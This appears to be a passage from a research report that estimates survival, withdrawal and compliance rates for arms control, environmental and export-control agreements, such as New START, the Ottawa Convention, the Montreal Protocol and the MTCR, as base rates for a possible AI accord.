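Both withdrawals were from treaties of unlimited duration. The ABM and INF treaties lasted a combined 61 years before the United States left them. Nobody withdrew from the four treaties with end dates, which ran for a combined 43 years. Four treaties are far too few to show that an end date prevents withdrawal, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on their withdrawal rate at 7 percent a year. But this record suggests that the main risk to a fixed-term accord is that it won't be renewed. Terms under these four treaties ended in 1977, 2009, 2021 and 2026, and Washington and Moscow agreed to an extension only in 2021.

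Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, three years before the treaty expired, and the United States responded by withholding data, notifications and access for inspectors. Counting the treaty as ended in 2023 would hardly change the rates, because it would remove only three of the 104 agreement-years. The choice of end date matters more for forecasting whether the two sides will keep to an agreement than for forecasting whether it will exist.

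Later events are harder to classify. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) recounts that in September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired without a US reply. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, report that Russia then said it would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did the same. A senior US official said he knew of no such agreement. The limits could outlast the treaty, as happened after 1977, so a forecast question about an accord should specify whether such informal restraint counts.

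All these estimates come from agreements between the same two governments, and one of them made both withdrawals, so the intervals in the table are probably too narrow. The estimates also depend on which treaties are included. Adding the two treaties on nuclear explosions would bring the total to about 175 agreement-years without adding any endings, and would raise the 75 percent estimate to 84 percent.

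Survival looks no better in a longer list of European agreements. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) gives the status of 29 agreements made between 1919 and 2015. One never entered into force, and only 10 of the other 28 (36 percent) are still in force. That isn't an annual rate, and a world war ended several of the agreements. Most of the survivors cover a single place, such as Svalbard, the Åland Islands or the Turkish Straits, while all four naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, which limited the fleets of rival powers, have ended.

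### The large multilateral treaties

None of the best-known multilateral treaties has ended. The NPT has been in force since March 1970, the Biological Weapons Convention since March 1975, the Chemical Weapons Convention since April 1997, the Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines since March 1999 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions since August 2010. By October 2026 they had run for a total of 181 agreement-years. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.7 percent on the annual ending rate and a lower bound of 85 percent on ten-year survival. Adding half an ending, as before, gives a best estimate of 97 percent for ten-year survival.

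These five are famous partly because they survived, so the estimate is somewhat too high. Adding the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, helps correct for this. It had been in force for 31 years when Russia withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the United States suspended all its obligations a month later. Other members still formally belong to it, but without Russia it no longer serves its intended purpose. Counting the CFE Treaty as ended gives one ending in 212 agreement-years, which lowers ten-year survival only to 95 percent.

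Single states have left, however, and most of these exits are recent.

| Treaty | State | Notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | North Korea | January 2003 | Legal status disputed |
| Cluster munitions | Lithuania | 6 Sep 2024 | 6 Mar 2025 |
| Ottawa | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 Jun 2025 | 27 Dec 2025 |
| Ottawa | Finland | 10 Jul 2025 | 10 Jan 2026 |
| Ottawa | Poland | 20 Aug 2025 | 20 Feb 2026 |

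Ukraine doesn't fit in the table. The Ottawa Convention prevents a withdrawal from taking effect while the departing state is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, which the text does not provide for. Ukraine is still a member under the counting rules, and the suspension is a separate problem for judging its compliance.

The Ottawa Convention has had five exits in 27 years. With about 150 members on average, or some 4,100 membership-years, that is an exit rate of around 0.12 percent a year, near the bottom of the range in Helfer's data for multilateral treaties in general. But the average is badly misleading for the states that had most reason to leave. Of the six European NATO members with a land border with Russia, five gave notice within eight weeks of each other and Norway stayed. A forecaster in 2020 who applied the average rate to Finland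 would have put its chance of leaving within six years at less than 1 percent.

The states with the largest arsenals don't appear among the exits because many of them never joined. The United States, Russia and China belong to neither the Ottawa nor the cluster munitions convention. Wan and colleagues count 111 states in the cluster munitions convention and note that Russia and Ukraine, which never joined it, have both openly used the weapons. A treaty can keep a good survival record because the governments that would have tested it never joined, and the same could be true of an AI accord without the leading AI powers.

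A treaty can also survive without being healthy. The latest of the NPT's five-yearly review conferences ended without agreement, as did the two before it (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*). The treaty is still active, though, and the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

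On the whole, the treaties that lasted are the less closely inspected ones. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as how deeply inspectors can go into a site and whether inspections happen automatically. START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54) scored highest, and all three have ended. The Biological Weapons Convention (19), the Antarctic Treaty (17) and the Seabed Treaty (14) remain in force.

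This probably reflects the number of parties, although it looks like support for Budlong's puzzle. The three top-scoring treaties each had two parties, so a single government could end them, and two of them had end dates. The scores also depend on weights the researchers chose, but the gap between 54 and 19 is too large for modest changes in the weights to matter much.

### How often members break the rules

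*Governing Insecurity*, Andrew Reddie's 2019 Berkeley dissertation, is one of the few statistical studies of compliance in arms control. Reddie built a dataset of how agreements are designed and compared compliance by agreement type, membership, verification and end date. According to Budlong's summary, the risk of noncompliance is substantial both for agreements with no verification and for those with the strictest kind, which lets one member demand that inspectors visit a particular site in another (a "challenge inspection"). Reddie found no significant difference between two-party and multilateral agreements.

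The high risk with no verification makes sense because cheating is then hard to detect. The high risk with strict verification could have several explanations. Negotiators may insist on challenge inspections when they already expect cheating. Inspectors with wide access may also find violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. Or strict inspection may itself raise the risk. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to assure others that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens that state's security. Reddie's result doesn't settle which explanation is right, so it isn't a reason to prefer weak inspections in an AI accord.

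Nearly all such research depends on who reported the violations. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the 99 verification mechanisms in the Alva Myrdal Centre's data. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In multilateral treaties, an international body carried out inspections in 47 percent of cases. The paper assigns the 99 mechanisms to 33 treaties, while the Centre's *Who Watches?* assigns them to 31, so the coding isn't entirely settled. The compliance record for treaties between Washington and Moscow is therefore mostly what each government has reported about the other. The two sides also had standing commissions for discussing suspected breaches in private.

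The United States publishes the most regular record of this kind. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers conduct in 2024 and uses two grades. A "violation" means the United States has determined that a state broke a binding obligation. A "compliance concern" means it has reason to suspect a breach, but the facts or the law remain uncertain.

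| Treaty | Violation | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| NPT and its safeguards | Iran, North Korea, Syria | Myanmar |
| Biological Weapons Convention | North Korea, Russia | China, Iran |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | None | Russia |

North Korea is listed in the NPT row because the United States considers it still bound by its inspection agreement, even though North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. Syria is listed for a nuclear reactor it never declared, a separate matter from its chemical weapons.

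The Biological Weapons Convention had 186 parties at the end of 2024, so the two violators are 1 percent of the membership, and adding the two states under suspicion makes 2 percent. These figures don't show that the other 98 percent comply. The convention has no inspectorate, and nobody has closely examined most of the remaining members. Only a little over 110 parties sent in the yearly declarations that all of them had promised. Many members also have no military laboratories that the rules would constrain, so their compliance is weak evidence of how governments behave when a treaty requires them to give up something they want. Among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, the State Department finds one violator (Russia) and one suspect (China).

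The record looks far worse for the six treaties that limited US and Russian forces. The United States formally accused Moscow of violating at least three of them. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty didn't allow one. Russia tested and deployed a ground-launched missile whose range, according to Washington, violated the INF Treaty. Under New START, Russia refused inspections and stopped sharing data, and the United States concluded that Russia might also have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. By that count, Moscow broke half of the treaties, although it seems to have kept to most of the numerical limits most of the time.

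The count includes only American accusations. Russia has also accused the United States of violations, alleging for example that US missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire missiles banned by the INF Treaty, which Washington denied. The State Department reported that the United States complied with all its obligations in 2024, but Russia would presumably conclude otherwise. A forecaster who used only one government's reports would get a compliance rate near 100 percent for that government and a much lower one for its rival.

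### Two violations with independent proof

Some violations no longer depend on a rival's word, and they show how long confirmation can take.

The Soviet Union kept its germ-weapons programme secret even after an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The State Department dates its first formal report on Soviet noncompliance with the Biological Weapons Convention to January 1984. The convention had no inspectors to investigate. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed the programme's existence in April 1992, when the convention had been in force for 17 years and the Soviet Union had already dissolved. The United States maintains that Russia absorbed the programme and never dismantled it, but nobody has confirmed this independently.

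In Syria, proof came much sooner. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, supervised their removal and destruction. Syrian forces nevertheless kept using chemical weapons. In August 2016, a little over two years after the earliest attack in their findings, investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015. In October 2017, the investigators held the government responsible for a sarin attack that April.

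The violations continued despite the proof, and the convention's members didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection of another, which is the convention's strongest tool. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to use such inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, which in Syria's case was Russia.

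Both treaties survived these violations without losing a member, so survival figures would not reflect the violations. A compliance count made at the time would have omitted the Soviet programme for years but included Syria's attacks fairly quickly. A treaty with inspectors can therefore easily appear to have more violations than one without them, even if its members cheat less.

### What a rival's accusation is worth

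The United States correctly accused the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons programme. It was also right that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty, as the Soviet government admitted in 1989. But in 2003 it wrongly claimed that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors found none after the invasion. These cases show that an accusation is evidence of a violation but can be false. They are too few to give an accuracy rate, and people remember them because they were dramatic.

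Accusations of noncompliance depend on politics as well as conduct. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020) introduces a US government history of Moscow's record from 1984 to 2020, in which noncompliance rises and falls with tension between the two countries. In that history, the U.S. State Department concluded that Moscow disregards some of its obligations when it sees the United States as an adversary. But the same pattern would appear if Moscow's behaviour never changed and Washington looked harder for violations, or complained more, when relations were bad. Both explanations are probably partly right, and a count of accusations can't separate them.

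American critics disagree about whether the reports overstate or understate violations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* objected that the 2020 edition assigned blame on little evidence, at a time when the administration was leaving several agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators to protect the arms control process. They could both be right about different periods, because a government has a reason to publicise violations of a treaty it wants to leave and to play down violations of one it wants to keep.

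Outsiders may have little evidence for judging an accusation of secret nuclear testing. In February 2026, a day after New START expired, a senior US official announced that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020. An international monitoring group said that it had detected no such event, according to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* noted that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report had not mentioned a Chinese test. The accusation could still be true, since the monitors could have missed a small or muffled explosion and the report has classified annexes. But the timing also suited the US government, which had just let New START lapse and wanted China included in the next treaty.

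An example with invented figures shows how much weight such a claim deserves. Suppose 10 percent of a treaty's parties are breaking its central rule, and a rival publicly accuses 60 percent of the violators and 10 percent of the innocent parties. Among 1,000 parties, the rival would accuse 60 violators and 90 innocent states, so an accusation would raise the chance that a party was in violation from 10 to 40 percent. If relations worsened and the rival accused 30 percent of the innocent parties, the chance would rise only to 18 percent. If the rival made no accusation, the chance would fall to about 5 percent in the first case, but it would fall much less if the rival had poor intelligence or was keeping quiet to protect a negotiation.

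An accusation deserves more weight when it names a site or weapon that others can check, when states with no stake in the dispute reach the same conclusion, or when the accuser loses something by making it. For the base rate, it is best to report separate totals for accusations and confirmed violations. Of the six treaties that limited US and Russian forces, the United States accused Moscow of violating three, and Moscow admitted to violating one, the ABM Treaty.

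## Environmental agreements: exits, endings and compliance

Governments seldom accuse one another of breaking environmental treaties. But the few environmental treaties with numerical limits have much fuller compliance records than arms control treaties, because their members must regularly report their own figures. The weakness of these records is that nearly all of the evidence comes from the governments being assessed.

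### What the main database contains

Most research on these treaties starts from the International Environmental Agreements Database (IEADB), which was built by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell at the University of Oregon and is now hosted by Laval University in Quebec. Under IEADB's *Definitions*, an agreement qualifies if it was made between governments, was meant to be legally binding, and had protecting or managing nature as a primary purpose. The editors leave out declarations, resolutions, action plans and other "soft law". This suits the comparison here, which treats nonbinding agreements as a separate type, but it means the database can't show how nonbinding environmental promises have fared.

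Some of the editors' other choices make a base rate hard to calculate. They count each amendment as an agreement and include treaties that never entered into force. They also include nuclear test bans, nuclear-weapon-free zones and treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which would then be counted as both environmental and arms control agreements. The editors group related texts into "lineages". The marine pollution lineage starts with a 1954 treaty on oil and three sets of amendments to it, followed by the 1973 MARPOL treaty that replaced it, a protocol and many more amendments. This lineage could count as one arrangement that has lasted seventy years or as many short-lived texts, depending on the counting rule.

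IEADB's *IEA Database Version Release Notes* report 1,275 multilateral agreements in January 2017 and 22 more by February 2018, along with about 2,250 two-party agreements. Today's total should be somewhat higher because states have concluded others since, including the 2023 treaty on the high seas. But growth in the database is a poor guide to growth in treaty-making. In early 2017 a team in Geneva added 510 two-party agreements at once, most of which the database had missed.

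The database also holds more than 45,000 membership actions (signatures, ratifications, entries into force and withdrawals), plus 35,000 that arose automatically when amendments took effect. An exit rate could be calculated from these, but no one seems to have published one, or a count of how many of the agreements have ended. The nearest figure is Schmidt's count of 39 unilateral exits among 454 environmental treaties, the same share as for all subjects together.

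### How often they end

Dates of entry into force give a rough estimate of how often environmental treaties end, as they did for arms control. By October 2026, ten of the best-known global treaties had run for a total of about 330 agreement-years, and none had formally ended. The ten are the whaling convention (in force since 1948), the convention on trade in endangered species (1975), the Montreal Protocol (1989), the Basel Convention on hazardous waste (1992), the biodiversity convention (1993), the UN climate convention (1994), the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants (2004), the Kyoto Protocol (2005), the Paris Agreement (2016) and the Minamata Convention on mercury (2017).

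Like the five famous arms control treaties, this sample is biased toward survival, because people remember treaties that last. Kyoto is also a doubtful survivor. Its parties still meet every year, so it isn't dormant by the five-year test, but it hasn't limited any party's emissions since 2020.

The sample leaves out two treaties on hunting fur seals in the North Pacific, both of which ended. The United States, Britain, Japan and Russia signed the first in 1911, and the herds recovered under it. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1940, and the treaty ended a year later. A successor took effect in 1957 and lapsed in 1984, when the United States failed to ratify an extension. Adding treaties because they failed biases the estimate the other way, so the true figure probably lies between the rows of this table.

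| What is counted | Endings | Agreement-years | Ten-year survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten global treaties | 0 | 330 | 98% | 91–100% |
| Same, with Kyoto ending in 2020 | 1 | 324 | 97% | 84–100% |
| Ten global treaties and two on fur seals | 2 | 387 | 95% | 83–99% |
| Both changes | 3 | 381 | 92% | 79–98% |

The estimate in the first row is calculated with half an ending added to the count, and its lower limit comes from the rule of three. All four estimates are close to the 95 to 97 percent for the large multilateral arms control treaties. The two fur seal treaties had only four parties each, and one government's decision was enough to end each treaty, as it was for the INF Treaty.

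### The best-known exits

| Agreement | State | Notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Canada | 15 Dec 2011 | 15 Dec 2012 |
| Whaling convention | Japan | 26 Dec 2018 | 30 Jun 2019 |
| Paris Agreement | United States | 4 Nov 2019 | 4 Nov 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | United States | 27 Jan 2025 | 27 Jan 2026 |

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol because it was going to miss its target. It had promised to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The exit took effect two weeks before the period closed, so Canada never had to make up the shortfall. The other parties agreed on a second round of targets that same month, but the round became legally binding only on 31 December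 2020, the day it ended. Japan and Russia declined to take targets in the second round, but they had announced this before Canada left, so its exit didn't cause their refusal.

Japan's exit did less damage. Japan left shortly after the International Whaling Commission, which runs the convention, rejected its proposal to resume commercial whaling. It started commercial hunts in its own waters the day after its exit took effect and stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where the International Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that Japan's research whaling broke the convention. The ban on commercial whaling continued for everyone else.

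The first US exit from the Paris Agreement lasted 107 days, until President Biden rejoined in February 2021. The agreement has had two exits in very roughly 1,850 membership-years, or about 0.1 percent a year, which is close to the Ottawa Convention's rate. Both exits were by the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, so the average is of little use for predicting whether the most important members will stay.

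In January 2026 the United States said it would leave 66 institutions, including the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after the UN receives written notice, so the United States can't be counted as having left before 2027. This exit would be harder to reverse than the exits from Paris. President Biden rejoined Paris by executive action, but the Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a later president would need a new Senate vote to rejoin it.

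### The Montreal Protocol, party by party

The Montreal Protocol has the best compliance data of any agreement in this comparison. It limits how much of certain gases each party may produce and consume, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. It first covered CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone, and now also covers HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs and do less harm to the ozone layer. In 2016, the Kigali Amendment added HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Most limits are a percentage of the party's average use in a set of earlier years, called its baseline. Each party must report its annual figures by 30 September of the following year.

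All 198 parties reported for 2023, and 112 had reported for 2024 by late August 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025). The secretariat listed five permitted deviations by four developed-country parties, for reasons such as laboratory use and by-products awaiting destruction. Japan accounted for two of them, one for production and one for consumption. Nine developing countries had exceeded their limits without a permitted reason, but their cases were still awaiting an explanation or a revised baseline.

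| Date | Parties that had reported for 2024 | Apparent or unresolved breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August 2025 | 112 | 9 | 8.0% |
| Early November 2025 | 185 | 16 | 8.6% |
| July 2026 | 197 | 8 | 4.1% |

The November figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), and the last row comes from its 2026 report of the same title. The rate in the first available report was twice the later figure.

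In total, 18 parties appeared at some point to have broken a limit for 2024. Six of them sent in corrected data. Zambia, for instance, had first reported HFC consumption 67 percent above its limit, then found that it had been counting both gas blends and their ingredients. Another four dropped off the list after seeking higher baselines. These eight were still open in July 2026:

| Party | Gases | 2024 consumption against the limit | Status in July 2026 |
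|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | HCFCs | 1% over (production 21% over) | Other parties barred from trading HCFCs with it |
| Israel | HCFCs | 2.7 times | Reported itself; within its limit in 2025 |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | HFCs | 1.8 times | Declared in breach; within its limit in 2025 |
| Tajikistan | HFCs | 8% over | Declared in breach for 2023; no plan submitted |
| Mali | HFCs | 4.4 times | Wants a higher baseline; evidence insufficient |
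| Cabo Verde | HFCs | 2.8 times | Has not replied |
| Guinea | HFCs | 0.5% over its original limit | Explanation pending; within its limit in 2025 |
| Saint Lucia | HFCs | 25% over | Deferred under a COVID-19 rule |

The first four cases are the firmest, at 2.0 percent of the parties that reported. Adding Mali, Cabo Verde and Guinea gives 3.6 percent, and adding Saint Lucia gives 4.1 percent. Armenia still hadn't reported, and if it was also over its limit, the share would be 9 of 198 parties, or 4.5 percent. So between 95 and 98 percent of parties complied with the limits in 2024, and 96 percent is a reasonable single figure.

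The breaches are even smaller by quantity. The excess in the six HFC cases totals about 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, less than 0.2 percent of what China alone consumed that year. According to an October 2025 addendum from the Ozone Secretariat, China was 7 percent below its HFC baseline and the European Union 76 percent below. In arms control, by contrast, the most serious accusations concern one of the two most powerful parties.

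Some of the improvement between November and July may reflect raised limits rather than lower consumption. Nigeria consumed 58 percent more HFCs in 2024 than its original baseline allowed, and the committee recommended a new baseline 65 percent higher, enough to put Nigeria just within its limit. Such revisions are reasonable because the baseline years for most developing countries were 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic depressed imports and many customs systems didn't yet track HFCs. The committee doesn't accept every request, and found Armenia's evidence insufficient at four meetings in a row. Some countries also ask for lower baselines, as Belize did when it requested a 67 percent reduction. Still, the earlier, higher breach rate is the better measure of whether states kept to the limits they first accepted.

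The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also reports a higher figure. It found that 14 of 122 countries, or 11 percent, were above their HFC baselines in the latest year they had reported (EIA 2025). The count excludes countries with no HFC baseline or recent data, and it predates many of the corrections. The limits on HFCs are the newest, so this figure may be the better guide to the early years of an agreement.

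### What self-reported data miss

The larger doubt is whether the reports are true. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that every party had supposedly stopped making, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. No government had reported the production, so for several years the official data showed full compliance with the ban on CFC-11. Emissions fell again soon after the discovery, probably because of the exposure.

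Something similar may be happening with HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. EIA puts global emissions well above the reported amounts, and KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes the same gap between national reports and atmospheric measurements. A global gap doesn't identify the country responsible, so it can't be used to count parties in breach. The parties have begun to pay for more monitoring stations, with about $11 million set aside so far for pilot projects and three other stations.

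The CFC-11 case is more encouraging than that of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, which stayed hidden for much longer. Gases mix into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them without entering the country that released them. It isn't clear that AI development leaves any comparable trace.

### How the procedure works, and who pays

A case begins when the secretariat finds that a party's figures exceed its limits and writes to ask why. The party has three months to explain or correct the figures. If that doesn't settle the matter, it goes to the ten-party Implementation Committee, which usually asks for a plan with yearly limits and a date for returning to compliance. The committee drafts a decision, and the annual meeting of all parties adopts it. A party can also report itself, as Israel did in 2025, when it said it had lifted import limits for its military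 and hospitals during the war.

The parties can respond to a noncompliant party with assistance, a formal caution, or suspension of some of its rights under the treaty. The committee spends most of its time on assistance, but it also presses parties to comply sooner. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, citing a volcanic eruption and a tourism boom, proposed a plan to return to compliance in the mid-2030s. Members called this too slow, and the government set a new target of 2027.

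The parties first used the third response in November 2025, when they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea. The country had been in breach in 2019, agreed to a plan, and then exceeded the plan's limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024 despite three cautions. North Korea objected that the plan had always depended on outside help, which UN sanctions prevented it from receiving. The penalty was also mild in practice, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. The parties therefore took about five years to impose the treaty's strongest penalty, and they imposed it on a country with very few allies.

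The procedure can also stall for political reasons. At the same November 2025 meeting, a dispute arose over who should represent Eastern Europe on the committee, according to IISD, a Canadian institute that covers environmental negotiations. Half of the committee's seats stayed empty until the parties held an extraordinary meeting in July 2026.

Funding probably does more for compliance than penalties do. Since 1991 richer parties have paid into the Multilateral Fund, which covers much of developing countries' compliance costs, such as converting factories, training technicians and running the offices that collect the data. The fund's managers approved more than $111 million of projects at a single meeting in 2026. Of the eight parties with open cases, three had no access to the fund: North Korea because of sanctions, and Israel and Tajikistan because the protocol doesn't class them as developing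 countries. Most of the others are small or unstable countries with weak record-keeping. Mali, for example, told the committee that importers' invoices and customs papers were unavailable because of the security situation since 2012.

The fund is now shrinking. Governments provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million carried over, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. EIA had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, though it asked only for an amount close to the earlier record. The size of the carry-over suggests that the fund had trouble spending its money, so the cut may do less harm than the totals imply.

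### Kyoto's binding targets and the pledges under Paris

Kyoto's compliance rate was even higher than Montreal's but is much less impressive. The protocol's first commitment period set binding limits on developed countries' emissions from 2008 to 2012. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen, examined the final accounts and found that all 36 countries that took part throughout had complied.

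Nine of the 36, including Japan and Spain, emitted more than their limits but complied by acquiring credits, as the rules allowed, from countries with spare allowances or from projects that cut emissions elsewhere. As a group, the 36 beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. The researchers attribute up to 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the allowances that Russia, Ukraine and others had left over because their industries had collapsed in the 1990s, before the treaty took effect. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, which it would have done without any climate policy.

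The figure of 36 out of 36 also leaves out two countries that had targets. Canada would have missed its target but withdrew, and including it gives 36 of 37, or 97 percent. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it broke no obligation. In a 1997 forecast of how many of the 38 countries with targets would meet them, though, it would count as a miss, which gives 36 of 38, or 95 percent. As with the Ottawa Convention, the compliance rate looks higher because some of the governments most likely to fail were outside the treaty.

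Under the Paris Agreement, governments choose their own targets, and the binding duty is to submit a new pledge every five years. The third round was due by 10 February 2025, and only 13 of 195 parties (7 percent) met the deadline, according to Carbon Brief, a climate news site. By comparison, 170 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties (86 percent) submitted their 2024 data on time.

Most governments eventually submitted their Paris pledges. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025年ベレン気候変動会議のサマリー* (2026), a summary of the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, describes most of the pledges as considerably late, a few as still missing, and the total as far short of the agreement's goal. The committee that oversees compliance can do little about this. When it found that most parties had not submitted, it sent them reminder letters. According to EnviroNews Nigeria, the committee describes its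 role as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Late reports should normally be counted separately from breaches, but this is harder to justify for Paris because submitting the pledge is the main thing the treaty requires.

Most of the pledges set targets for 2030 or 2035, so it isn't yet known whether governments will meet them. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.3 to 2.5 degrees of warming this century if governments fulfilled their pledges and 2.8 degrees under the policies then in place. Governments as a group were therefore not on course to meet their own targets, although a country that misses its target breaks no rule. A forecast question about "compliance with Paris" could resolve at 7 percent if it is about pledges submitted on time, at well over 90 percent if it is about pledges submitted at all, or not until 2035 if it is about emissions.

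### Whether high compliance means shallow commitments

All of these figures are open to the objection that states may comply so often because most treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in their 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They called the size of the required change a treaty's depth, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. They were replying to the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had argued that states mostly keep their treaties and that failures usually come from unclear text or a government's lack of means, so the remedy is help rather than punishment.

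A small model shows why. Suppose two countries each gain 10 from every unit of pollution that either of them cuts, and that cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone would cut 10 units, because beyond that point the next unit costs it more than it gains. Now let a treaty require each to cut 10 + *d* units, where *d* is the treaty's depth. A country that cheats by going back to 10 saves 10*d* + *d*²/2 in costs and loses 10*d* in benefits, so its net gain from cheating is

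*d*²/2.

Cheating brings a gain of 2 in a treaty with a depth of 2, and a gain of 18 in a treaty with a depth of 6. Because tripling the depth multiplies the gain by nine, a penalty strong enough for the first treaty would be far too weak for the second. A treaty with a depth of zero needs no enforcement and will have perfect compliance.

Kyoto fits this argument well. The countries with the easiest targets complied without effort, one country with a hard target left, and another never joined. Paris fits too, because it lets governments set their own targets, which can be shallow.

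The usual reply is that the Montreal Protocol required large changes. Its parties have eliminated 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, which had been used worldwide in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers. The original text only required parties to cut CFC use by half, and compliance stayed high as they tightened this to a full phase-out.

But depth is measured against what states would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler studied the cuts countries made in the late 1980s, before the limits took hold, and concluded that the original protocol might have been largely symbolic. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes, which made each later step cheaper. These points seriously challenge the claim that the 1987 text was deep, but they apply less well to developing countries. By 2024 those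 countries' HCFC consumption had fallen to 36 percent of the baseline while demand for cooling grew, and it is hard to believe that they would all have done this without limits or outside money.

Downs and his colleagues never claimed that deep treaties must fail, so Montreal's record doesn't refute them even if the treaty was deep. Montreal banned trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty and paid poorer members to comply, which reduced the incentive to cheat or stay out. Several of the open cases from 2024 look more like what the Chayeses described, with missing invoices and offices that don't answer letters. The 96 percent figure is therefore a fair starting point for an AI accord with comparable money and trade rules, but too high for a demanding accord without them.

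The Kigali limits on HFCs will soon provide a better test. So far, most developing countries have only had to freeze consumption at the baseline, and six of the eight open cases already involve HFCs. The first cut, of 10 percent, is due in 2029, at the end of the fund's smaller three-year budget.

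## Export-control arrangements: COCOM, Wassenaar, the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Most of the evidence on export-control arrangements comes from four of them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group are still running. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which restricted Western sales to the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War, closed in 1994. It is fairly clear whether export-control arrangements have survived, but there is almost no public evidence on compliance, because members mostly tell only each other what they have sold or refused to sell. By contrast, anyone can look up how much of a controlled gas a party to the Montreal Protocol used last year.

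### From a shared list to a licence

*The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) describes the MTCR's procedures in unusual detail, based partly on interviews with officials. The regime's members, called partners, keep a technical list with two categories. Category I holds the most sensitive items, above all complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members promise to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to applications to export these. Category II holds less capable systems and many parts and materials with civilian uses, such as propellants and navigation equipment, and members have more latitude in deciding whether to export them.

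A company that wants to sell a listed item applies to its own government. The UK government's *UK export control list* (2025) marks entries with a letter for the arrangement they come from, such as M for the MTCR and W for Wassenaar. Officials weigh the application against the MTCR's guidelines, which leave the decision to each government's "sole and sovereign judgement". If they refuse, they can notify the other members through a confidential database that the French foreign ministry runs. The notice helps the others avoid selling the customer what the first government refused. Under Wassenaar's looser rules, a member may approve a sale of dual-use goods that another member has refused, and only has to tell the others afterwards.

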